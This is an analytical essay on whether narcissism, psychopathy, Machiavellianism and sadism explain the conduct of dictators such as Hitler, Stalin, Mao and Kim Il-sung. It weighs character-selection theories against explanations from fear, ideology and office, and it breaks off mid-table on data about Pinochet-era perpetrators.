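# Dark-triad and sadistic traits among twentieth-century dictators

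## The traits, the questionnaires and the rulers in question

Since the Second World War, psychologists, psychiatrists and historians have disagreed over whether dictators such as Hitler and Stalin were by nature more vain, callous or cruel than other people, and over how much of what their governments did such a nature could explain. Recent work mostly uses four "dark" traits: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Psychologists developed these categories and their questionnaires largely by studying students and other volunteers who answered questions about themselves. Little of this research concerns dictators. Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found 40 English-language studies of real politicians since 2002, only three of which dealt solely with dictators.

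### Four overlapping traits

Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with entitlement and a need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a lasting readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends. Psychopathy is callousness and lack of remorse, often with boldness and impulsive or antisocial conduct. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (Buckels, Williams and colleagues, 2023) brings together experiments that tie each trait to a particular behaviour. Narcissism best predicts who turns aggressive after an insult, and Machiavellianism best predicts who puts the most effort into designing an online scam. Psychopathy predicts who will cheat when cheating is risky, and sadism predicts who will do extra work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

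Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy make up the Dark Triad. In *The Dark Triad of personality* (2002), Paulhus and Williams gave 245 students standard questionnaires to test the claim that the three were a single trait. The scores were moderately correlated, but not closely enough to support the claim. Later researchers added sadism and called the four traits the Dark Tetrad.

Biographers often have plenty of evidence about one of a ruler's traits and little about another, so it matters how much the traits overlap. Psychologists measure the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 when two scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Its square gives the share of variation that the two scores have in common. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) reports correlations with sadism of 0.58 for psychopathy, about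 0.45 for Machiavellianism and about 0.27 for narcissism. Sadism therefore shares roughly a third of its variation with psychopathy and about 7 per cent with narcissism. A ruler who covered his country with statues of himself was very probably a narcissist, but the statues are almost no evidence of whether he enjoyed other people's pain.

Some psychologists doubt that all four traits are separate. *Measuring the dark triad* (2025), a meta-analysis of two short questionnaires, cites a comparison in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy shared nearly 80 per cent of their variance. The figures for psychopathy and sadism vary widely. *Psychopathy and Sadism* (Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.24 across 19 samples, mostly of offenders, and correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in a sample from outside the justice system. Part of the gap probably comes from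 the measures, because researchers who study offenders tend to look in case files for signs of sexual sadism, whereas the general questionnaires for the two traits contain some very similar statements.

*The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) proposed that one underlying disposition produces all of these traits. This disposition, called the Dark Factor or D, is a tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. D is modelled on general intelligence, the common factor that psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest.

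The Dark Triad and Dark Tetrad capture this core only fairly well. In *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) estimated D for 1,676 German adults from 16 scales, then from 63,002 smaller combinations of those scales. The Triad and Tetrad estimates each correlated at 0.85 with the 16-scale estimate, while the typical set of four traits reached 0.90. Admiration-seeking narcissism weakened both sets because much of it lies outside D, whereas Machiavellianism lies almost entirely within it.

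### Cruelty as a means and cruelty enjoyed

A ruler who orders torture to get the names of conspirators uses cruelty as a means. If he would stop once he had the names, the order is not evidence of sadism, because a sadist would want the suffering even if it gained him nothing. Machiavelli's advice also concerns cruelty as a means. In the passage that Smith and colleagues quote, a prince "ought not to mind the reproach of cruelty" so long as his subjects stay united and loyal.

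Lobbestael and colleagues describe an experiment in which people dropped insects into a machine that seemed to grind them up. Participants who had been led to think poorly of the insects killed more of them than those who had been led to think well of them, but reported no more pleasure in it. If the same holds when the victims are people, and an insect experiment gives little support for that, then a large number of deaths is poor evidence that the man who gave the orders was sadistic.

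Psychologists distinguish direct sadism, the pleasure of inflicting pain, from vicarious sadism, the pleasure of watching others inflict it. Dictators rarely do the killing themselves, so for most of them the useful evidence would concern vicarious sadism: whether they went to watch, asked for details, or dwelt on them afterwards when they had no practical reason to.

### Traits and disorders

All four traits run from low to high, and nearly everybody has a little of each. The essay *What is malevolence?* stresses that words such as "psychopath" and "narcissist" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off points along that range. A personality disorder is a clinical diagnosis, and it normally requires a lasting pattern of behaviour that causes the person distress or damages his ability to function. In *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018), the psychiatrist Kenneth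 Dekleva repeats his colleague Allen Frances's point that a leader whose supposed symptoms cause him no distress and have not stopped him from functioning probably does not meet the criteria. A man can therefore score extremely high on a dark trait without having a disorder.

The traits also match official diagnoses unevenly. Narcissism corresponds directly to narcissistic personality disorder, while Machiavellianism has no clinical counterpart. Psychopathy has no separate entry in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American psychiatric handbook, which includes it under antisocial personality disorder. That diagnosis relies heavily on a record of law-breaking and irresponsible conduct, so it fits a career criminal better than a cold and disciplined official.

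Sadistic personality disorder appeared in an appendix to the manual in the late 1980s as a candidate for future editions. It described people who were cruel and demeaning for the pleasure of it. Later editions left it out because, as Lobbestael and colleagues explain, psychiatrists thought it too hard to tell apart from the antisocial and narcissistic disorders. The manual still includes sexual sadism disorder, but that diagnosis concerns sexual arousal. Some questionnaires, including one that researchers have used to assess Hitler, still have a scale for sadistic personality disorder.

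### T scores and agreement between raters

Clinical questionnaires usually report a T score, which shows how far someone lies from the average of a comparison group. The average is 50, and every 10 points is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Suppose ordinary people average 20 points on a narcissism scale, with a standard deviation of 5. Someone with 30 points then has a T score of 50 + 10 × (30 − 20) / 5 = 70. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2 people in 100 get that far, and 70 is a common clinical threshold. (The raters who scored Hitler for sadistic and narcissistic disorder put him at about 76 on each.)

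When other people supply the answers, researchers check whether the raters agree. They call this inter-rater reliability. Imagine two historians who complete the same questionnaire about three rulers:

| | Ruler A | Ruler B | Ruler C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First historian | 78 | 62 | 50 |
| Second historian | 76 | 64 | 52 |

The correlation between the two rows is above 0.99, so the ratings are about as reliable as ratings ever get. But if both historians based their ratings of Ruler A on the same memoir by an exiled enemy, and his true score was 60, both would be wrong by at least 16 points despite the high correlation.

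A correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between two raters' scores. If a third historian gave the rulers 58, 42 and 30, his scores would correlate perfectly with the first historian's. But he would put no ruler over the threshold of 70, while the first historian put Ruler A over it. A study can therefore report excellent reliability and still leave open whether any of its rulers was abnormal.

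### Judging a ruler at a distance

The biographical case study is the oldest method. In 1943 the psychoanalyst Walter Langer wrote a secret profile of Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. According to Dekleva, Langer's team studied Hitler's writings and speeches, films of his rallies, medical reports, and the accounts of defectors and others who had met him. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post joined the CIA in 1965 and built a unit there to do similar work. His profiles followed a leader from childhood through young adulthood to midlife, and sometimes ended with a label such as "malignant narcissism", a proposed syndrome that no official manual recognises. A case study can cover a whole life, but it also lets the writer choose which episodes count. Dekleva acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested the results of Post's work.

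In an informant rating, someone who knew the ruler, or has studied him, answers a standard questionnaire about him instead of writing an essay, and the researcher compares the total with the scores of ordinary people. Smith and colleagues found that 80 per cent of their 40 studies relied wholly or partly on ratings by outsiders, whether academics, clinicians or voters.

Fixed questionnaires are hard to apply to rulers because some of their statements describe the job. The Short Dark Tetrad, a common questionnaire, has 28 statements, seven per trait. *Psychometric Examination of the Proposed Specifiers for Conduct Disorder Self-Report (PSCD)*, a study of Brazilian adults, gives as examples "People see me as a natural leader", which counts towards narcissism, and "It's not wise to let people know your secrets", which counts towards Machiavellianism. Almost any head of state would have to agree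 with the first, and any dictator who hoped to survive would agree with the second. Dekleva warns that psychologists developed many such tests on white Western men and that norms for other cultures may not exist, which matters for any assessment of Mao or Kim Il-sung.

In speech analysis, coders or software search transcripts of a ruler's speeches and count features that are supposed to reflect a trait or a belief, such as how often he refers to himself. The procedure is easy to repeat and does not depend on the memories of enemies or courtiers. But the results do depend on who wrote the speech, and staff often write a dictator's public speeches. Researchers have seldom used the method to study dark traits. Only three of the 40 studies analysed language, and their subjects were American and Australian politicians.

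### Who counts as a dictator

A dictator rules a state whose people cannot remove him in a free election and whose courts and parliament cannot restrain him. Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common* describes how the political scientist Barbara Geddes sorts dictatorships into military regimes, one-party regimes, authoritarian monarchies and personalist regimes. A personalist dictator decides alone, and no party, army or court can overrule or remove him. He usually has a cult of personality and controls the security forces himself, and he takes advice from relatives and loyal cronies. In the other types of regime, several people may share power, as they did in the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union after Stalin.

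The definition of a dictator does not include cruelty. Science Norway counts Frederik VI, who ruled Norway without a parliament until 1814, as a dictator but adds that he was not necessarily a tyrant. This matters when estimating how common the traits were, because dictators chosen for their atrocities would be bound to look sadistic.

Four rulers supply most of the biographical evidence.

- Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933 and ruled as dictator until he killed himself in April 1945. He began the Second World War in Europe, and his regime murdered about six million Jews.
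- Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, defeated his rivals by the end of that decade and ruled until his death in 1953. Millions starved after he forced the peasants into collective farms, and in 1937 and 1938 his police shot some 680,000 people.
- Mao Zedong founded the People's Republic of China in 1949 and led it until he died in 1976. His Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation from 1958 to 1961, ended in a famine that killed between 15 and 45 million people.
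- Kim Il-sung, a former guerrilla whom the Soviet occupation authorities backed, led North Korea from its foundation in 1948 until his death in 1994. He invaded the South in 1950, built a network of political prison camps and left the country to his son, Kim Jong-il.

### Character, circumstance or no verdict

On one view, the dictators' characters account for much of the harm. Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that rulers with highly elevated dark traits contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history, and they count all four of these men among them. They grant that instability and extremist ideas matter too, but they point to people who rose within autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. If the office alone made men cruel, these leaders should have become cruel too.

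Those who stress circumstance point out that a dictator has reason to fear a coup, may hold a doctrine that permits killing, and has subordinates who are afraid to bring him bad news. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist interviewed by Science Norway, treats Mao's famine as an example of how catastrophic a personalist dictator's mistakes can be. Power might also change the man who holds it. In another of the insect experiments that Lobbestael and colleagues discuss, people told to kill five insects at the start felt better about the killing afterwards than people who began with one. Character and circumstance can both influence the same person. *What is malevolence?* describes Stalin as a man who probably had elevated dark traits and who also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism.

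Other critics think that nobody can settle the matter from a distance, and the American Psychiatric Association forbids its members from giving professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. The ratings can also lead to circular reasoning, because a rater who knows about the massacres will infer callousness from them, and a historian may then use that callousness to explain the massacres. Althaus and Baumann concede that biographers may see dark traits everywhere in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same traits in leaders who did good.

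## The view that dictatorship draws and rewards dark personalities

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm (1963) granted that some people are killers and sadists as ruthless as Hitler and Stalin, but called them "the exceptions rather than the rule". If he was right, it is odd that two such exceptions ruled Germany and the Soviet Union at the same time. People who trace the dictators' cruelty to character usually answer that dictatorship selects for cruel people. In their view, those with strong dark traits want power over others more than most people do, and they have an advantage when the contest for power is violent because they will betray and kill rivals whom a more scrupulous person would spare. The winner then holds an office in which nobody can restrain him.

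People can hold this view and still think that character alone does not make a dictator. According to Simon & Schuster's summary of Dean Haycock's book *Tyrannical Minds*, a future tyrant has to be born with the potential for brutal traits, have a childhood that strengthens them, and come of age while his country's political system is unstable. On this account, most people born with that potential never have the opportunity to become tyrants.

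### Malignant narcissism from Fromm to Post

Fromm introduced the term "malignant narcissism" in 1964. According to the Kirkus review of *The Heart of Man*, he treated extreme narcissism as one part of a "syndrome of decay", alongside a love of death and an infantile attachment that he called incestuous symbiosis. He thought that absolute rulers, from the pharaohs to Hitler and Stalin, lived on the border between sanity and madness. Unlike an ordinary man who believes he is a god, a dictator can force everyone around him to agree, so the belief comes to seem reasonable. His suspicions also have some basis, because many people do want to kill him. Fromm expected the condition to get worse, because the more godlike the ruler tries to be, the more isolated and frightened he becomes, and he responds to the fear with more power and cruelty.

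Otto Kernberg, a psychoanalyst, later gave the term "malignant narcissism" a clinical meaning. Immelman (2001), in *Malignant Leadership*, credits him with the syndrome and lists its four components as pathological narcissism, antisocial features, paranoid traits and unconstrained aggression. The syndrome only partly overlaps with the Dark Tetrad, since it includes paranoia and leaves out Machiavellianism. A biographer who finds malignant narcissism in a ruler and a psychologist who gives him a high Dark Tetrad score may therefore be relying on different evidence.

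Jerrold Post, the CIA psychiatrist, applied the concept of malignant narcissism to Saddam Hussein, who ruled Iraq from 1979 to 2003. He told the student newspaper The GW Hatchet that Saddam was not psychotic but had extreme dreams of glory, a paranoid outlook and no conscience. He told Ferguson (2002) of Arab News that a malignant narcissist "uses whatever aggression is necessary to achieve his goals". This describes cruelty as a means to an end, although many accounts of malignant narcissism include sadism.

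Post traced Saddam's condition to his childhood. History News Network reports that Saddam's mother was so depressed that she tried to abort him, then sent him to an uncle when he was born. He returned to her at three, and his new stepfather abused him. Post called the result a "wounded self", but added that most people with such a background grow up insecure and ineffective, and only a minority become malignant narcissists. No one could therefore have predicted from Saddam's childhood alone which kind of adult he would become.

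### Glad's account of why tyrants go too far

In *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, the political scientist Betty Glad (2002) used the syndrome to explain how rulers change in office. She asked why tyrants shrewd enough to win power so often undermine themselves once they have it. Machiavelli had advised a new ruler to use cruelty to establish himself and then to use less of it, because a ruler whose cruelties multiply cannot last. But historical tyrants tend to grow crueller after they are secure, when they have less to gain from cruelty, so the pursuit of power cannot be the whole explanation.

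She describes the tyrant as a narcissist with a severely deficient conscience, and begins by arguing that these traits can help him rise to power in a chaotic country. He can lie to his allies and intimidate his opponents without guilt, and his boundless confidence attracts followers. He can also present his lawbreaking as principled resistance, as Hitler did against the Weimar Republic and Stalin against the tsar. His suspicion is useful too, while real plotters surround him.

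At this stage he still needs allies, and his rivals will exploit his mistakes, so he has to keep his wilder fantasies to himself. Absolute power removes these limits. Glad argues that his "reality testing", the ability to tell facts from wishes, then declines, and the fantasies start to guide his actions. Following Post, she adds that each success strengthens the ruler's belief that nothing can go wrong. She gives the example of Hitler, who sent his army into Russia without proper winter clothing because he expected another quick victory. The blog Talentcel and Narcissism Research reproduces the passages containing this example in *Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*.

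The cruelty grows for a related reason. Glad compares absolute power to a narcotic because the relief it brings does not last. The tyrant knows that the crowds are cheering his public image rather than him, and that his victims have friends and relatives who want revenge. He becomes more suspicious and attacks more people, which gives him more enemies to suspect. In her view, how this ends depends on the political and social situation.

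This theory has the advantage of explaining why a dictator becomes crueller after twenty years in office, which character alone cannot explain if it stays much the same. Glad argues that the cruelty was in his character all along and that power let him act on it.

Her method gives the theory only limited support, however. She defined a tyrant as a man who rules without law, for his own advantage and with extreme cruelty. She then surveyed ancient tyrants and found that practically all of them were grandiose, insecure, extraordinarily cruel and eventually out of touch with reality. Because her definition already included cruelty, the other three findings are more informative, but they came from writers such as Plato, who already believed that tyrants end up mad. Her modern cases were Hitler, Stalin and Saddam, three of the most notorious rulers of the century.

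The theory is also hard to prove wrong. Rosenthal observes, in a working paper on narcissistic leaders, that psychological biographies often use grandiosity to explain both a leader's rise and his downfall. Unless the theory can predict when confidence will stop helping a leader, it will fit almost any career, including Stalin's, which ended with his death in office rather than a downfall.

A study of Saddam's statements during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 allows a rough test. It appears in *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* (2003), a collection that Post edited. The researchers scored the statements for integrative complexity, which measures how far a speaker recognises several sides of a question and connects them. Saddam's average was 2.2 in the first half of January 1991 and fell to 1.2 when the American-led coalition began bombing. It rose to 3.1 as the bombing continued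 into February, fell to 1.4 during the ground attack and recovered to 2.8 after the ceasefire. The study suggests that he began to look for a compromise once his simpler strategy had plainly failed.

A man whose fantasies had fully replaced his judgement would probably not have adapted in this way. The scores suggest that the decline Glad describes is partial and that a severe enough shock can interrupt it. They do not refute her account, because people can reason in complicated ways from false beliefs, and Saddam had already made the disastrous decision to invade Kuwait.

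### Wanting power, winning it and keeping it

The idea that dictatorship selects for dark traits combines three claims: that people with the traits want power more, that they are better at seizing it, and that they keep it longer. Each could be true without the others, and their effects would multiply. In a hypothetical population, 1 person in 100 has extremely high dark traits, so the odds are 1 to 99. If such people are five times as likely as others to compete for absolute power, the odds among competitors are 5 to 99. If they are also four times as likely to win, the odds among dictators are 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. If they also rule for twice as long on average, they account for about 29 per cent of dictators' total years in power. Even strong selection at every stage could therefore leave most dictators without extreme traits.

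Taylor (2021), in *The problem of pathocracy*, cites research that found a strong link between the Dark Triad and a desire for dominance. But some of that link is a matter of definition. Althaus and Baumann, for example, define Machiavellianism partly as an obsession with gaining power or wealth.

Taylor also compares business with the general population, in which about 1 per cent of people show psychopathic traits. A survey of Australian office workers concluded that 5.6 per cent of them had a psychopathic supervisor, and the management scholar Simon Croom has put the share of psychopathic senior managers at 12 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Australian one counts workers rather than bosses, so one psychopath with a large staff would raise it greatly. The figures also do not show that the traits came before the job. David Owen, a former British politician,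 and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson describe a "hubris syndrome" that develops in heads of government, although they think that narcissism drew these leaders to power.

The claim that dark traits help people seize power rests mainly on Althaus and Baumann's argument that where the rule of law has broken down, people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage. The argument is plausible, but the data Taylor offers come from elections. Nai and Toros studied 157 leaders who competed in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They found that all 14 "strongmen" among them scored high on the Dark Triad, especially on psychopathy. The strongmen stood out for their autocratic tendencies, so the result links the traits to a style of politics and is only indirect evidence about who wins a civil war or a purge.

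A better test would compare the winners of violent struggles with the losers. The men Stalin defeated in the 1920s were also revolutionaries who had helped win a civil war, so a general willingness to kill may not explain why he beat them.

Some psychopathic traits could be a handicap. The Psychopathy Checklist, a standard clinical measure, covers two groups of traits, one consisting of cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other including impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. In the forum version of their essay, Althaus and Baumann argue that people who are cruel and guiltless but not impulsive are probably more dangerous than people who are all three, because they can plan for years and hide what they are like. If that is right, a long struggle for power would favour cold, patient men and eliminate many of the impulsive, violent men who make up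 much of the prison population.

It is less clear whether the traits help a ruler stay in power. A man without remorse can kill potential rivals before they act, and Glad notes that Hitler, Stalin and Saddam all built overlapping networks of spies. Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung each ruled for more than twenty years and died in office. But Glad's theory implies that the traits harm a ruler once he is secure, because he makes reckless decisions and needless enemies. The Gulf crisis study links Saddam's survival to his resilience under pressure, which is not a dark trait. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how long rulers rated high and low on the traits lasted in similar regimes, because a strong party can also keep a mild man in office.

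### Lobaczewski's pathocracy

The Polish psychologist Andrzej Lobaczewski extended the idea of selection from the dictator to his whole government. He had lived under Nazi and then communist rule, and the Polish authorities arrested and tortured him for his work. According to Taylor, he could not publish his book *Political Ponerology* until he escaped to the United States in the 1980s. The book describes "pathocracy", in which a small minority of people with personality disorders takes control of a society of normal people.

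In Taylor's summary, a pathocracy begins when a disordered man becomes a leader and ordinary people mistake his impulsiveness for decisiveness and his narcissism for confidence. Others with similar traits then see an opportunity and join him, while conscientious officials resign or lose their posts. Eventually people without empathy or conscience fill the whole government. They use propaganda and the promise of a great future to draw the population into persecuting supposed enemies. Lobaczewski believed such governments always fall in the end, because most people still have a conscience.

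The theory's account of officials is useful because a dictator needs many people to carry out his orders. If brutal men promote one another, the regime's character could outlast any single ruler. But the evidence for the theory is weak. The studies Taylor cites in its favour concern managers, business students and elected politicians. None measures how common personality disorders were among Nazi or Polish communist officials, as the theory requires. A decent official may also leave a government, or an ambitious one join it, without having a disorder.

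The prediction that pathocracies always fall is also doubtful. Taylor counts Nazi Germany as confirmation, but foreign armies destroyed it. Kim Il-sung's regime has outlived him by more than thirty years.

### The worst catastrophes

In their 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann focus more on how much harm dictators with dark traits did than on how many such dictators there were. Besides Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung, they name Saddam, Mussolini, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot as rulers with clearly elevated dark traits. They point out that Hitler, Mao and Stalin were directly involved in several of the greatest atrocities in history, and infer that more harm tends to occur under more malevolent autocrats.

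They say only that there "seems to be" such a correlation, and add that it would not prove that the traits caused the harm. Political instability could explain the correlation, since it makes mass killing easier and also helps ruthless men rise to power. They even think it plausible that extremist ideologies have had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities. They concentrate on personality partly because it is neglected, while tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. That reason has no bearing on what caused the catastrophes.

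To show that a dictator's personality caused his actions, they need to show that a different man in the same office would have acted differently. In the closing chapter of *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, Post and Stephen Walker cite a similar condition from the political scientist Fred Greenstein, who added that the leader's actions must also affect the outcome. A personalist dictator's actions usually do, so the dispute is over whether someone else would have done the same.

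Althaus and Baumann respond by citing comparatively benign autocrats, including Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos I of Spain, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk of Turkey and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. They add that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but did far less harm. The Soviet comparison is more convincing than the list because the doctrine and the party stayed roughly the same, though circumstances had changed. For example, Stalin had already collectivised agriculture, so Khrushchev did not have to.

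The list of benign autocrats does not show that the traits made the difference, because Althaus and Baumann offer no independent measurements of these men and say only that the men "seemed" more benevolent. Their warning about hindsight applies here too, since anyone who knows that Gorbachev let the Soviet bloc go peacefully will find it easy to think him kind.

Althaus and Baumann also deny that ideology and character are separate causes. In studies of ordinary people, those with higher dark traits are more likely to support political violence and extremist movements. Leaders can also reshape a doctrine to suit themselves, as Stalin and Mao did. And psychopathy predicts homicide, including planned and unemotional killing, so they think it would be surprising if it played no part in large-scale killing. The comparison with homicide is limited because a murderer usually has to kill in person,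 whereas a dictator can order others to kill. The comparison still supports the claim that the traits made some difference, which is all that Althaus and Baumann say they need to show.

### Reasoning from notorious cases

The view's main weakness is that its holders start from the most notorious rulers. Glad required cruelty in her definition, and Althaus and Baumann began with three of the deadliest men in history. Most dictators are much less famous, and a later estimate of how common the traits were has to correct for that. The problem also affects the argument about harm, because if nearly all dictators had strong dark traits, those traits would not explain why Hitler, Stalin and Mao killed so many more people than the rest.

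Althaus and Baumann could reply that their concern is with the worst dictators, not the average one. If a handful of rulers caused a large part of the century's political killing, and their characters contributed to it, then those few matter more than dozens of unremarkable military rulers. This is a fair defence of their practical conclusion that societies should try to keep such people out of power. It does not establish how common the traits are among dictators or how often rulers who have them commit mass murder.

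Althaus and Baumann also argue that the most dangerous people are good at hiding their traits, so a dictator's harmless reputation may be misleading. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Churchill, who saw Chamberlain's mistake, then said that he was not wrong about Stalin, although they allow that such remarks may have been diplomatic. But if visible cruelty counts as a sign of malevolence and its absence may be a sign of concealment, no biography could count against the theory.

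Rulers who inherited power offer a fairer comparison. Althaus and Baumann point out that hereditary monarchs should be no more malevolent than the general population, because they did not have to compete for the throne. If violent struggles select for dark traits, men who seized power should show more of them than men who inherited it. Althaus and Baumann's own examples are mixed. Marcus Aurelius came to the throne by succession and ruled well. Commodus, whom Glad counts among the tyrants, and Kim Jong-il both succeeded their fathers. The comparison is imperfect because dark traits are partly genetic, so the son of a man who fought his way to power may inherit his temperament.

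## The view that fear, ideology and office explain the cruelty

People who explain the dictators' cruelty by fear, doctrine or the effects of long rule claim that a fairly normal man in the same position would have done much of the same harm. This claim doesn't require Hitler or Stalin to have been normal.

### Purges as self-protection

Dictators have good reason to fear the people closest to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed about two-thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

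Svolik argues that nobody can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies. A new ruler needs support from the army, the police and the party, so he promises their leaders a share of power. No court can hold him to the promise, and the allies can protect themselves only by threatening to overthrow him. He gains by quietly taking more than his share, and they often cannot tell until he is too strong to remove. It can therefore be sensible for the dictator to purge his allies, or for them to attempt a coup.

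A frightened ruler may kill people even when most of them are innocent. If each of his 20 generals independently has a 5 per cent chance of plotting against him, the chance that at least one is plotting is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. He cannot tell who is plotting, but shooting all 20 would remove the danger, although on average 19 would be innocent.

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe adds that terror leaves the ruler less well informed. The more his subjects fear him, the more eagerly they all profess loyalty, and the less he can learn from what they say. On Wintrobe's account, even a sane ruler would become suspicious, whereas Glad treated a tyrant's growing suspicion as part of his disorder.

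Fear gives a ruler a motive for a purge, but he must also be willing to carry it out. A ruler who kills his generals because he fears a coup weighs his own life and ignores theirs, which is close to the definition of callousness. Another ruler might resign or flee, and coups can also be guarded against without killing anyone, for example by moving officers between posts or splitting the armed forces into rival services.

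Self-protection may explain why Stalin had marshals and party leaders shot, but most of the people his police shot in 1937 and 1938 were peasants, petty criminals and members of national minorities, who could not have staged a coup. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin wanted to destroy a possible "fifth column" before a war. If so, Stalin feared these people largely because of their class or nationality, and his ideology contributed a good deal to that fear.

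### Killing for a doctrine

At least officially, the SS wanted Jews killed but disapproved of men who enjoyed killing them. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told his generals that most of them knew what it was like to see hundreds of corpses lying together. He praised them for having remained "decent" and presented the murder of the Jews as a hard duty. Earlier that year an SS court had sentenced an officer named Max Täubner to ten years in prison for killing Jews without orders and with great cruelty. The judges said they were not punishing him for killing Jews as such.

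Himmler had strong reason to flatter his generals, so his speech is weak evidence of what they felt. Historians have better evidence about the Soviet leaders, because they can compare public speeches with secret records. J. Arch Getty and Oleg Naumov, who published many of those records in *The Road to Terror* (1999), found that Stalin's circle talked about enemies much the same way in private as in public. Men who used the doctrine only as a pretext would have had less reason to repeat it to one another.

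Doctrine also explains killings that did nothing for a ruler's safety. In July 1944, while its armies were retreating, the German regime deported the Jews of Rhodes to Auschwitz, although they posed no threat to its hold on power.

None of this rules out dark traits. A callous man can be a sincere believer, and a sadist can use a doctrine that permits killing as an excuse. But belief cannot be the whole explanation, because many people who held the same doctrines opposed the killing or took no part in it.

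### What long power does to a ruler

David Owen and Jonathan Davidson made the case for hubris syndrome in the journal *Brain* in 2009, after studying American presidents and British prime ministers. They listed 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice, a habit of equating oneself with the nation, and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three, including one of five that belong to no recognised personality disorder. Owen and Davidson think it usually fades once he loses power.

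Researchers could check this by following leaders into retirement, but many dictators die in office or soon after losing it. The symptoms of hubris syndrome also have little to do with cruelty, and half of them are also symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder. The syndrome might help explain why Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, but it does much less to explain the death camps.

Experiments give some support to the idea that power changes conduct. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let volunteers divide real money between themselves and their followers. Volunteers with more followers and more freedom in dividing the money more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored as honest behaved better at first, but over time power corrupted them too.

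Taking money from strangers in a laboratory is very different from ordering executions. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 came closer to real cruelty, since young men playing guards humiliated others playing prisoners. But recordings later showed that the experimenters had urged the guards to be tough. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) tested who volunteers for such studies by placing two almost identical newspaper advertisements, only one of which mentioned "prison life". The people who answered that one scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism and lower on empathy than those who answered the other. Character may therefore have influenced who took part in the Stanford experiment, which became famous as proof of the power of circumstances.

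### The Nuremberg defendants

If circumstances are enough to produce mass killing, many of the officials who organised it should be psychologically ordinary. Allied staff had a chance to examine this in 1945, when they gave leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist interprets a person's descriptions of a series of inkblots.

*Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007) summarises Eric Zillmer and colleagues' later analysis of the results. The only striking similarity among the 21 defendants was their intelligence, which was above average in all and very high in most. Zillmer's team also reviewed more than 200 tests of ordinary German soldiers and Danish collaborators. These men differed from the leaders mainly in education, occupation and social class, and the team found no single Nazi personality.

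Earlier readings of the same inkblot records show how much it matters whether interpreters know whose records they are. Florence Miale and Michael Selzer, who knew, concluded in *The Nuremberg Mind* (1975) that most of the defendants were psychopathic. The psychologist Molly Harrower then mixed some of the records with other people's, without names, and gave them to experts, who could not pick out the Nazis.

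Harrower's comparison was fairer, but the Rorschach test may have been too weak to find anything. James Wood and colleagues reviewed the research in 2010 and found that Rorschach scores barely distinguished psychopathic offenders from other offenders. Psychopathic defendants might therefore have produced ordinary scores. Several of the defendants could also have had strong dark traits even if the 21 men had no trait in common.

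### Pinochet's officers

*Psychopathy and crimes against humanity* (Hare, Rocuant-Salinas and colleagues, 2022) used a much better measure to assess men convicted of atrocities in Chile under Augusto Pinochet, who ruled from 1973 to 1990. Chile had built a special prison for such men, and 101 of its 120 inmates agreed to take part. Of these, 49 had convictions for kidnapping and 44 for murder. Almost all had served in the armed forces or the police, and 20 were generals or brigadier generals. Their average age when interviewed in 2016 was 71.

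The researchers used the Psychopathy Checklist, in which a trained assessor interviews the person, reads his files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. They compared the men with 209 ordinary Chilean prisoners, with an average age of about 35, and with 101 men over 50 whom psychologists had recruited from their own friends, neighbours and colleagues.

| | Convicted under Pinochet | Ordinary prisoners | Men in the community |
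| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average total (0 to 40) | 21.1 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| Grandiosity, deceit and manipulation (average per item, 0 to 2) | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Callousness and lack of remorse | 1.64 | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| Impulsive and irresponsible living | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.24 |
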